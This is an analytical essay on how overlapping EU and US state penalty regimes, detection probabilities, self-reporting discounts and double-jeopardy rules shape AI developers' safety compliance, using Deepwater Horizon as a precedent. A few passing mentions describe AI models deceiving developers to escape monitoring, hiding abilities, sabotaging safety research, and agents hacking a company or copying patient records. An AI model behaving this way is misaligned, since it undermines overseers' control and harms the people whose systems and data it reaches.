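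The same article says that overlapping rules can be substitutes or complements. Offshore drilling is an example of complements. *Deepwater Drilling*, a study of law and safety in that industry, finds that raising the liability limit might do little to make small, judgment-proof companies safer. It therefore recommends combining a higher limit with compulsory insurance, which would also add an outside monitor.

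### Five ways regimes interact

In the running example, the developer saves $200 million a year by skipping a precaution, which adds $500 million of expected harm. Suppose the Commission has a 10% chance of proving the omission and imposes the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The expected penalty is $150 million, too little to make the developer buy the precaution. Now add a state regime with the same chance of success and a fine of only $1 million. What the developer should expect to pay depends on how the two enforcers, and the developer itself, behave:

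| Interaction | Expected penalty | Does the developer buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| The fines add up, but each enforcer works alone | $150.1 million | No |
| One enforcer's finding alerts the other | $285 million | Yes |
| Enforcers share findings, but each relies on the other and halves its effort | $146 million | No |
| The developer settles with the state first, and the Commission drops its own case | $135 million | No |
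| Enforcers share findings, but conflicting duties raise the cost of the precaution to $300 million | $285 million | No |

### Sharing what one enforcer finds

The state's fine adds almost nothing by itself, since a 10% chance of paying $1 million costs the developer $100,000 a year. The state's investigators add much more. The chance that both enforcers miss the violation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 19%. If either finding leads to both fines, the expected penalty is

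0.19 × $1.501 billion ≈ $285 million

Less than $200,000 of that comes from the state's fine, so a body that could investigate but not fine would do almost as well. The US Chemical Safety Board, for example, investigates industrial accidents and publishes its findings but cannot penalize anyone. An AI equivalent, however, would also have to look for omissions that hadn't yet hurt anybody.

The state must share what it learns with the Commission. In 9% of years, only the state finds the violation. If it told the Commission in fewer than about 37% of those cases, the expected penalty would stay below $200 million. The state might not tell the Commission because its investigator had to keep the developer's documents confidential, or because it settled before the Commission heard of the case.

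The calculation also assumes that the enforcers use different sources of information. If both read the same safety framework and wait for the same incident report, they will mostly find the same violations. The expected penalty falls below $200 million again if the Commission would have found more than about two thirds of the state's cases anyway. Downer argues in *When failure is an option* that aviation regulators' reliance on redundancy leads them to predict imperfectly how it works in practice. AI regulators could make a similar mistake by counting authorities instead of sources of information. The Commission would probably learn more from an Illinois audit than from another copy of a report it already has.

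Sharing findings works when the Commission has missed a violation, but not when it knows about the violation and chooses to do nothing. In that case the developer pays the state's $1 million and keeps the rest of its $200 million saving. Guarding against a captured enforcer requires either a second enforcer that can impose a large penalty itself, such as a data protection authority, or victims who can sue for damages.

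### Leaving the work to someone else

Each enforcer may do less because the other exists. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows that a system with more redundancy can become less reliable for this reason when people operate it. If the Commission and the state each halve their effort, and each one's chance of success falls to 5%, the chance that at least one finds the violation is

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

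The expected penalty is then about $146 million, less than the Commission achieved alone, because the total effort is the same but the two enforcers sometimes waste part of it by finding the same violation. The developer keeps buying the precaution only if each enforcer's chance of success stays above 6.9%, so their effectiveness can fall by about 30% but not by half.

State officials have a particular reason not to investigate. Investigating a frontier developer could easily cost more than the $1 million the state can win, while almost all of the deterrent value comes from a fine that another government collects. A state that considered only its own costs and revenue would leave the investigation to the EU. Agreements to split the cost of investigations, or to give a state a share of a fine it made possible, would correct this. Attorneys general who seek publicity might investigate anyway,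 so the motives that Lemos and Minzner criticize could have a benefit here.

### Settling with the mildest enforcer

A developer under investigation by several authorities can choose which one to settle with first, and the mildest is usually the best choice. It can then tell the others that it has already paid and corrected the problem. Suppose the two enforcers don't share findings, but the Commission drops its case whenever the state has settled. In the 1% of years when both find the same violation, the developer pays $1 million instead of $1.501 billion. The expected penalty falls to $135 million, so the extra regime weakens deterrence.

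The expected penalty could fall much further, to $190,000, if the enforcers shared every finding, the state always settled first and the Commission always deferred, because the developer would then never pay more than $1 million. But the Commission has no obvious reason to accept a small Californian settlement as punishment for a breach of EU law. Deference is more likely between authorities inside Europe, where the law sometimes requires it. De Hert and Hajduk note, for example, that authorities cannot impose a cybersecurity fine for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined.

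The terms of a settlement matter as much as the amount. In American courts, a company convicted of a crime usually can't deny the same facts when victims sue it later. Companies therefore prefer settlements that admit nothing and keep the evidence private. These settlements also deprive other enforcers of the information that makes a regime with small fines valuable.

### The cost of conflicting duties

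Conflicting technical requirements can discourage a developer from paying for a precaution. Suppose two regimes demand the same test in incompatible forms, and running both versions costs $300 million a year. If the expected penalty for skipping the tests is $285 million, the developer skips them, even though they would prevent $500 million of harm. Duplicate paperwork doesn't by itself have this effect, because the developer owes it whether or not it takes the precaution.

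DOT Europe proposes a single platform and a single template for reporting incidents in the EU. This would cut costs and might help different enforcers learn about a failure at the same time. But it also wants to stop different regulators from investigating the same practice, which would remove much of the benefit of overlap. In the running example, barring the state from investigating what the Commission was responsible for would save the cost of one inquiry but lower the expected penalty by $135 million.

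### Deepwater Horizon

Stacked penalties have precedents outside AI. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than three million barrels of oil escaped over nearly three months. Prosecutors, regulators, states, local governments and private victims all made claims against BP. Most of the public ones appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, which describes the civil settlement of 2015 and the cases before it:

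| Claimant | Reason for payment by BP | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors | Criminal sentence, including money for restoration | $4 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading investors about the spill | $525 million |
| Federal government | Civil penalty under the Clean Water Act | $5.5 billion |
| Federal and state trustees | Damage to natural resources | $8.1 billion, plus up to $700 million |
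| Federal government | Other costs and claims | $600 million |
| Five Gulf states | Economic losses | $4.9 billion |
| Local governments | Economic losses | Up to $1 billion |

Other companies paid too. Transocean, which owned the rig, paid $400 million in criminal fines and penalties and a $1 billion civil penalty. An investor with a 10% stake in the well settled for $90 million.

BP's total cost had reached about $65 billion by January 2018 (Bousso, 2018, *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*). The payments in the table come to about $25 billion. Private claims and the cleanup account for most of the rest, and one settlement program handled nearly 400,000 cases. BP paid another $1.2 billion toward its settlement in 2025 (MarketBeat, *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*).

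Most of this was not repeated punishment. The criminal sentence, the Clean Water Act penalty and the SEC penalty add up to about $10 billion, or 15% of the total, and even that includes $2.4 billion for restoring natural resources. The other payments mostly covered different losses to different people, which is consistent with Bartholomew's argument. The clearest overlap is between the criminal and civil cases under the Clean Water Act, since both punished BP for spilling the same oil.

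The SEC's case concerned BP's separate duty to investors. According to the SEC (2012), BP told them that the well was leaking 5,000 barrels a day, although its own data showed that the flow could be as high as 146,000. Civil penalties under the Clean Water Act can depend on the number of barrels spilled, so an honest estimate for investors would also have been evidence for a larger environmental fine. Critics of overlap describe this kind of pressure against candor. BP eventually paid both the SEC penalty and the Clean Water Act penalty.

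The criminal case also led to a sanction outside the courts. The government barred BP for 16 months from new offshore leases and from renewing fuel contracts with the US military, PBS reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked a court to declare the contract ban unlawful. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lifted the ban in March 2014 in return for BP accepting five years of ethics and safety requirements with an independent auditor.

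### What happened after the penalties

Smaller, earlier penalties failed to prevent the spill. The EPA's agreement with BP (2014) lists one BP subsidiary's 2007 conviction under the Clean Water Act and another's 2009 conviction under the Clean Air Act. The second followed a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. The two largest penalty cases in the history of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, also involved BP facilities, according to Offshore Technology, and both predate the spill. These authorities had exposed serious weaknesses at BP, but a different agency supervised its offshore wells, and a finding deters only if it reaches somebody who can act on it.

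BP's later record is mixed. In September 2022, two brothers died in a fire at its refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) found that a 2019 incident there had given warning signs of a catastrophe, but that BP had not taken the steps needed to prevent another incident. It also found similarities to Texas City. OSHA proposed a penalty of $156,250, about three minutes' worth of the record $28 billion profit that BP reported for 2022 (Insurance Journal, *Investigators Cite BP Training, Safety Failures in Ohio Refinery Deaths*, 2023).

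A larger fine might not have saved the two workers. The fire caused about $597 million of damage and lost use at the refinery, so its owners already had a strong financial reason to prevent it. The weakness was in noticing and acting on a warning. Penalties improve how well warnings are handled only if they lead managers to spend more on finding problems.

BP's own figures look better. Process safety events, such as leaks of hazardous material, fell from 62 in 2021 to 27 in 2025, according to Drilling Contractor's *Environment, Social and Governance* (2026). BP sold the Toledo refinery during that period, so the two counts don't cover the same operations. They also don't show how the company changed immediately after the spill.

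The government created a separate safety regulator for the whole offshore industry and made companies adopt safety management systems that independent auditors check. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) finds, however, that commitment to these systems remains uneven. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) counts nine losses of well control in 2013, none in 2017 and four in 2021. Relative to hours worked, the 2021 figure was almost twice the 2013 peak.

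No spill from 2011 to 2021 came close to the size of Deepwater Horizon. This is weak evidence that the penalties worked, because the industry also went about 20 years without a major offshore disaster before 2009, and nobody had faced a $65 billion bill during that time. We also can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the new rules.

The new regulator's enforcement also varied. Claims Journal's *10 Years After BP Spill* (2020) describes a decline in inspections and citations that accelerated under the first Trump administration. A former Interior Department official saw this as a sign that safety gains were unraveling, while an industry representative said inspectors were concentrating on major hazards instead of technical breaches. Either way, a developer that expects its main regulator to relax enforcement has more to fear if other enforcers can still penalize it.

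### When overdeterrence is a real danger

In the running example, the expected penalty for the omission is $285 million, still well below the $500 million of added harm. Overlap between regimes brings the penalty closer to the right level, and it would have to add at least another $215 million before the developer had any reason to overspend on precautions of this kind.

Large fines under two regimes could exceed that level. If the failure also broke the GDPR, and a data protection authority had its own 10% chance of proving it, the maximum combined fines would be $3.5 billion. If the regulators shared their findings, the expected penalty would be $665 million, and the developer might buy a $600 million precaution to prevent $500 million of harm. But at the average fines in earlier EU cases, 1.6% of turnover for abuse of dominance and 0.15% under the GDPR, the expected penalty would be about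 $166 million, and the developer would skip even the original $200 million precaution.

Overlap with a small-fine regime can't deter the $2.2 billion launch, because that gain exceeds the two fines combined.

Minor breaches are different because a single fine can already match or exceed the harm. Four fines of $1 million for an incomplete document are excessive, even though each is trivial to a company with $50 billion of turnover. Companies will probably respond by delaying releases, producing defensive paperwork and becoming reluctant to share information. Smaller developers would be affected most, at least under laws that don't exempt them.

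More enforcers also make more mistakes. Suppose each of two enforcers has a 2% chance of wrongly fining a developer that took the precaution. With shared findings, the chance of a wrongful fine rises to almost 4%. Taking the precaution still saves the developer about $226 million in expected fines, compared with $120 million under the Commission alone, so the developer takes it despite the extra errors. For a disputed reporting rule, where compliance is uncertain, the errors could outweigh the gain.

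Critics of anti-bribery enforcement also warn that strict laws in rich countries cede business to companies from countries that don't enforce such laws. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law* attributes this view to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, among others, and describes a paper written in reply. For AI, the objection is weaker inside Europe, where the AI Act also binds foreign developers, than in places where a developer beyond the reach of American and European enforcers could compete without facing any of these penalties.

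Authorities can limit excessive penalties without giving up the benefit of a second investigation. *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement* recommends that damages in overlapping cases offset each other, so that a company doesn't pay several times for the same thing. In the running example, deducting the state's $1 million from the Commission's fine would lower the expected penalty by only $190,000. For a minor breach that draws four $1 million fines, the same deduction would bring the total back to $1 million.

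## How likely a violation is to be detected and proved

A developer can be penalized for skipping a safety test only if someone outside the responsible team notices, an authority learns of it, and the authority shows that the omission broke a legal duty. The detection probability is the chance that all three happen and a penalty follows.

Nobody has measured these chances for frontier AI. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

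| Step | Skipped test, no incident | Skipped test, then a hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 80% | 100% |
| An authority learns of it | 50% | 100% |
| The authority proves a breach | 50% | 60% |
| A penalty follows | 60% | 80% |
| All four | 12% | 48% |

When there is no incident, the developer escapes punishment 88% of the time, even though none of the steps looks hopeless. In the running example, a 12% chance of the maximum $1.5 billion fine costs the developer $180 million a year on average, so it skips the $200 million precaution. Even if every step succeeded four times in five, the authorities would punish only 41% of violations.

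Strengthening the weakest steps does the most to increase the probability that a violation is detected and proved. If someone always noticed the violation, that probability would rise only from 12% to 15%, whereas if proof were certain, it would double to 24%. An attack on a hospital makes the first two steps certain, but such attacks are rare, so a developer deciding whether to run a test will mostly consider the 12%.

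### Incident reports

New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The two states define such incidents identically, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk.

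A skipped test that has hurt nobody is therefore not an incident, and the developer doesn't have to report it. Incident reports help authorities punish violations that have already led to incidents, but they do little to raise the 12%.

The deadlines also run from different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which gives it some reason not to investigate thoroughly. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Neither deadline starts while the developer is unaware that anything is wrong. A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice for a week that its agent was hacking another company.

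Reports in California go to the Office of Emergency Services, and those in New York go to the Department of Financial Services, rather than directly to the Attorney General, who can sue. The New York department must consider passing a report on but can decide not to.

Other disclosures are more likely to reveal an omission. Both states require a developer releasing a frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. Anyone can compare that summary with the developer's safety framework. But Gluck notes that neither law explicitly requires particular tests, so a test missing from the summary is a violation only if the developer promised it in its framework.

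### Questions from the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office can ask a developer about its safety work before anything goes wrong. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

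The total of more than 30 companies, which the Commission announced a week later, overstates how many it questioned about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked the 30-odd companies about copyright. It questioned some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how they protect models from theft by people or by AI, give outside evaluators access, respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and monitor how customers use a model after release.

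These questions could expose a missing safeguard that no incident has revealed. Euractiv explains that the Commission must ask a second time before it can fine a developer for not answering. A harder problem is that the answers come from the developer, and officials can't ask why a test wasn't run if they don't know it exists.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers may be more candid in a dialogue than in an investigation, but they do not always volunteer enough information. After incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, the office judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized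 in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Staff numbers limit how many answers the European Commission's AI Office can check. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

### Insiders and auditors

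Employees often know about a skipped test long before any regulator does. Suppose ten people know, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer lets only three people know, the chance falls to about 14%.

The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers of AI models or systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two more. Businesses that build products on a model can use one to report its developer. These businesses see how the model behaves with real customers, which the developer's staff may not. Anyone can use the other to complain, but only about AI systems that the office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot.

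SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing staff who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. According to Gluck, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who hears that the company skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

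Independent auditors can look for an omission without waiting for an employee to take the risk of reporting it. Illinois's annual audits of large developers begin in 2028. Suppose an audit has a 50% chance of revealing the skipped test in the first column of the table, whether or not anyone else does. The audit then raises the chance that an authority learns of the omission from 40% to 70%, and the detection probability from 12% to 21%. The expected EU fine becomes $315 million, which is enough to make the developer buy the precaution.

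This would work only if the Commission saw the audit's findings, because Illinois's own penalties are far too small. The auditor would also have to be willing to upset a client that can hire a different auditor the next year. Developers release models much more often than once a year, so an auditor may find the omission only after a newer model has replaced the untested one.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

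The first public accusation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group that used the developer's own documents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model of any kind that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework required safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

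OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model clarified the wording's meaning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous.

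The facts were also in dispute. OpenAI, which had written the framework, admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. To decide whether the safeguards applied, it relied on indirect tests it had chosen and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A prosecutor would have had to convince a court either that the framework required the safeguards regardless of autonomy or that the model was autonomous enough to need them.

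The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. This doesn't show whether OpenAI complied. The first two steps were easy here because an outsider spotted the possible breach within days and made it public. Any difficulty came later, in proving a breach and deciding whether a fine of a few million dollars was worth the effort.

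A developer that sees the outcome of such a dispute may write its next framework more vaguely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed, provided they follow it and don't lie about it. A company can therefore comply more easily if its plan promises little. Lawmakers could adopt the contract law rule that lets courts interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. This would give developers a reason to write clearly, though they could still promise little.

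The AI Act depends less on developers' own wording because the law itself sets out the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. However, those duties are broad, and the Commission still has to show that they apply. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Charging less for a confession

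An authority can avoid much of this uncertainty if the developer reports its own violation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what a confession should cost. Let *r* be the penalty for a developer that reports itself, with *f* the full penalty and *p* the detection probability as before. A risk-neutral developer that has already broken the law reports when

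*r* ≤ *pf*

Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting *r*, the fine for a developer that confesses, equal to *pf*, the expected fine for one that stays silent. Because the two are equal, the discount for confessing doesn't make violations more attractive. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate those who confess.

Suppose better enforcement has raised the detection probability to 20% and the full fine is $1.5 billion. Four possible penalties for reporting have these results:

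| Penalty for reporting | After a violation, the developer | Average cost of violating |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (no discount) | Stays silent | $300 million |
| $1.2 billion (20% discount) | Stays silent | $300 million |
| $300 million (80% discount) | Reports | $300 million |
| Nothing (full amnesty) | Reports | $0 |

A 20% discount on the penalty would not persuade the developer to report its own violation. A full amnesty would, but it would also remove the reason to comply, because the developer could skip the $200 million precaution every year, report the violation and owe nothing. Amnesties make more sense for cartels, where one member's confession exposes the others.

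Confessions also let an authority concentrate on the developers that haven't confessed. Suppose there are ten developers, and the AI Office can examine two a year and always proves any violation it examines. Four of the ten stand to gain billions by launching early and will violate whatever the fine. If those four report themselves, the office can use both examinations on the other six. If one of the four stayed silent, it would be one of seven developers that hadn't reported, so its chance of being examined would be 2 in 7, up from 2 in 10 when nobody reports. The office could therefore raise the reporting penalty from $300 million to about $428 million, and so deter more of the other developers, without hiring anyone.

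For a dangerous model, learning of a violation early may matter more than the saving in staff time. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. Similarly, a regulator that learns of a skipped test before an attack can demand the test or restrict the model.

The discount for confessing should shrink as evidence accumulates. If the developer confesses only after the hospital attack, when its chance of punishment is 48%, it should pay $720 million instead of $300 million. This encourages developers to report early, because one that waits until journalists call gets a much smaller discount.

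Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why violators might still not report themselves. The discount may be too small, which they thought was common in practice. Some violators underestimate the risk of punishment or don't realize that they have broken the law. Others know that they are unlikely to be caught. Ambiguous frameworks make the second reason especially important for AI, because a developer that reads its framework as OpenAI did would believe it had no violation to report.

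### Why heavier fines can bring more concealment

Developers can also make violations harder to detect. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) added this possibility to the standard model of deterrence. Higher fines give offenders more reason to spend money on avoiding punishment, so Malik concluded that the highest possible fine is not always best. This qualifies Becker's case for rare but very large fines.

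Suppose the developer can cut its detection probability from 20% to 10% by spending $40 million on keeping the omission secret. It might split the work among teams so that few people see the whole picture, or route sensitive discussions through lawyers. The precaution still costs $200 million a year:

| Fine | Average cost of violating openly | Average cost of violating and hiding it | Cheapest choice |
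|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $60 million | $70 million | Violate openly |
| $1.5 billion | $300 million | $190 million | Violate and hide it |
| $3 billion | $600 million | $340 million | Buy the precaution |

In this example, raising the fine from $300 million to $1.5 billion doesn't make the developer pay for the precaution. Instead, it spends $40 million on secrecy, which halves its chance of being caught. A $3 billion fine is enough to make it take the precaution, although a developer with a $2.2 billion launch at stake would still violate and hide it. Concealment also affects how large the fine for a self-reported violation should be, because a developer that can hide a violation at a cost of $190 million won't report it if reporting costs $300 million.

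A higher fine still makes violating more expensive in this example, but by less than it would without concealment. In another model, from *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006), harsher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests but more crime. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) find that a higher fine for price-fixing can lead cartels to overcharge more, but only where the authorities also run a leniency program. Both results are theoretical and neither concerns safety rules, but the cartel result is a reason not to assume that large fines and discounts will both help when combined.

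An obvious remedy is to punish concealment separately. Stanley (1995) argued that penalties should depend partly on how much an offender concealed, if the authorities can measure it cheaply. In the example, suppose the fine is $1.5 billion for an open violation and $3 billion for a hidden one. Hiding then costs $340 million on average and not hiding costs $300 million, so the developer gains nothing from secrecy and buys the precaution. The AI Act may not allow this, because if its 3% ceiling covers a lie and the omission together, lying would not increase the fine for a developer already facing the maximum.

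Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, doubts that penalties for hiding evidence work well, even where the law allows them. They discourage offenders from hiding evidence, but they also encourage those who still hide it to cover up having done so. Sanchirico prefers procedures that make concealment harder by exploiting the limits of people's memory and reasoning and how easily conspiracies fall apart. Investigators could, for instance, question members of a safety team separately. SB 53 already makes concealment slightly harder by requiring a developer that redacts parts of its published framework to keep the full version for five years.

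Sanchirico treats concealment mainly as a waste of resources. At an AI developer it could do more harm, because the safest way to avoid an incriminating test result is not to run the test, and the developer then misses any warning the test would have given.

### What experts expect to work

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), researchers at RAND, an American research organization, asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to compare penalties with other ways of preventing AI catastrophes. The experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three online rounds in January and February 2025. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and members can revise their views after seeing the group's responses.

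The experts had doubts about most of the categories, and by the last round they were more skeptical that most were feasible. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising.

The low rating for audits is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The panel judged feasibility as well as desirability, and it met before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Illinois adopted mandatory audits the year after the panel met. The experts also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, so they may have rated strict measures lower partly because they didn't expect Congress to pass them. The opinions of 24 experts also can't show how developers would respond.

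Romanosky and colleagues' preference for disclosure fits the arithmetic better, because raising a fine does not help an authority find a skipped test and can make the developer hide the omission more carefully. They suggest well-designed disclosure programs and legal safe harbors for researchers, which would let outsiders probe a model for dangerous flaws without fearing a lawsuit from its developer.

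## Whether penalties from different regimes may be added together

The maximum fines under the AI Act and the GDPR add up to 7% of a developer's turnover, but a developer can face both for the same acts only if European law lets two authorities fine it. European law often allows this, provided that the authorities coordinate and keep the total in proportion to the offence. American law sets looser limits, and no general rule requires the European Commission and California to deduct each other's fines. Some members of Congress want to replace the state AI regimes with a federal one, which would simplify the overlap.

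### The European rule against double punishment

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence. This rule, known as *ne bis in idem* ("not twice for the same thing"), protects companies as well as people. It also covers fines that the law calls administrative if the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty makes them criminal in substance. In *Sanctions under EU GDPR and recent data regulations*, Tielemans expects fines under the GDPR and the EU's newer digital laws to meet this test, because they are severe and meant to punish. The rule doesn't stop victims from suing for damages, which only compensate for a loss. It probably doesn't cover an order to withdraw a dangerous model either, because such an order is meant to protect the public.

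Before 2022, an authority in a competition case could fine a company again for the same acts if its law protected a different interest from the first authority's law. Van Cleynenbreugel (2022) notes that the Court of Justice had used two readings of the double jeopardy rule, "same facts" and "same offence". The Court chose "same facts" in two cases decided on 22 March 2022.

One case concerned bpost, Belgium's main postal company. In 2010, bpost began calculating bulk discounts for each sender separately, so businesses that combined mail from many senders no longer earned a discount on the total. The postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in July 2011 for discriminating against these businesses. In December 2012, the competition authority fined it €37.4 million for abusing a dominant position through the same discounts. A Belgian court later annulled the first fine because it found no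 discrimination. bpost argued that the second fine therefore punished it for acts of which a court had cleared it.

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* judgment (2022), two cases concern the same offence if their facts are identical, in competition law as in every other field. The facts are identical if they involve the same offender and are "inextricably linked together in time and space". Similar facts are not enough, and the interest that each law protects is irrelevant at this stage.

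The other case, *Nordzucker*, involved two German sugar producers, Nordzucker and Südzucker, whose representatives had discussed the Austrian market by telephone. The German competition authority fined Südzucker €195.5 million for a cartel and mentioned the call in its decision. When the Austrian authority brought its own case, a Vienna court dismissed it because Germany had already punished the agreement reached during the call, according to LexBlog's *European Court of Justice clarifies scope of protection against double jeopardy* (2022). The Court of Justice ruled that Austria could still punish the cartel's effects in Austria unless the German authority had based its decision on a finding about the Austrian market, as the Court's press release, *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), explains.

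### Conditions for a second penalty

Even when the facts are identical, a second authority may impose a fine under a different law if it meets several conditions. The Court left Belgian judges to apply them to bpost but indicated how it saw most of them:

| Condition | The Court's view of the bpost case |
|---|---|
| Clear rules let a company predict that two authorities may act and that they will coordinate | A Belgian law on cooperation between the authorities would be a suitable framework |
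| The two laws have complementary aims | Postal rules open up the market, while competition law keeps competition undistorted |
| The authorities coordinate their cases and decide them close together | Decisions 17 months apart seemed close enough for complex cases that ran partly in parallel |
| The total penalty matches the seriousness of the offence | A second fine larger than the first is not disproportionate for that reason alone |

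The Court acknowledged that nobody can check all of these conditions in advance, because some depend on how the authorities behave. Its Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had proposed making the protected interest part of the initial test, which would have let authorities know earlier whether they could act. Under the Court's approach, an authority that fails the conditions violates the ban by bringing the case at all, so the Commission would need to coordinate from the start.

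### One failure under the AI Act and the GDPR

In the hospital case, the developer skipped a cybersecurity test and its agent copied patient records. The Commission could fine it under the AI Act and a data protection authority could fine it under the GDPR. Whether those fines concern the same facts depends on which breaches the authorities choose:

| AI Act breach | GDPR breach | Same facts? |
|---|---|---|
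| Releasing the model without the test | Failing to secure personal data, because of the same missing test | Probably |
| Reporting the incident late to the AI Office | Reporting the data breach late to the data protection authority | Arguable, since one delay broke two duties |
| Misleading the Commission's investigators months later | Failing to secure personal data | No |

The second authority to fine the developer for the missing test would have to meet the *bpost* conditions. It could argue that the GDPR protects personal data while the AI Act's rules on models deal with large-scale danger. Tielemans describes a similar argument for combining the GDPR with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-style law for the largest online platforms. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which include data protection, so the developer could reply that it is being fined twice for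 the same harm to privacy. The Commission would have a stronger case if it based its fine on the danger to patients' lives and left the stolen records to the other authority.

Coordination may be harder to show. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining a company's compliance with the GDPR must consult the data protection authorities. The AI Office may have a comparable duty, but a general duty to cooperate is less predictable for companies than a law that specifies which authorities will share what information.

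The rule applies only once one decision is final, and Tielemans points out that parallel cases may leave a company with no final decision to rely on. The first decision to become final can block another penalty, even if its case began later. In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (2023), an Italian authority had fined Volkswagen €5 million over cars with emissions-cheating software. While Volkswagen was appealing, German prosecutors fined it €1 billion, and that fine became final when Volkswagen accepted it. The Court of Justice held that the Italian fine could not stand if the facts were identical and the authorities had not met the conditions for a second penalty, even though Italy had imposed its fine first.

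An AI developer could exploit this by accepting a small data protection fine at once and appealing every larger one. An acquittal on the merits also counts as a final decision, as it did for bpost, so a weak data protection case that failed in court could endanger a strong case under the AI Act.

Deducting an earlier fine does far less damage to deterrence than barring a later one. In the running example, with the 19% chance of punishment that two enforcers achieve by sharing findings, the results are:

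| Treatment of the two fines | Total | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays both maximum fines in full | $3.5 billion | $665 million |
| Both authorities impose the maximum, but the second deducts the first fine | $2 billion | $380 million |
| An average GDPR fine comes first, and the Commission deducts it from the AI Act maximum | $1.5 billion | $285 million |
| An average GDPR fine comes first and bars the AI Act fine | $75 million | $14 million |

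The developer buys the $200 million precaution in every case except the last.

### Earlier fines under the AI Act

Authorities setting a fine under Article 99 of the AI Act, its general article on penalties, should consider earlier fines where appropriate. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, these include fines that other market surveillance authorities have imposed on the same company for the same infringement, and fines under other EU or national laws for the same act or omission. Article 99 doesn't require authorities to deduct these earlier fines from the new one.

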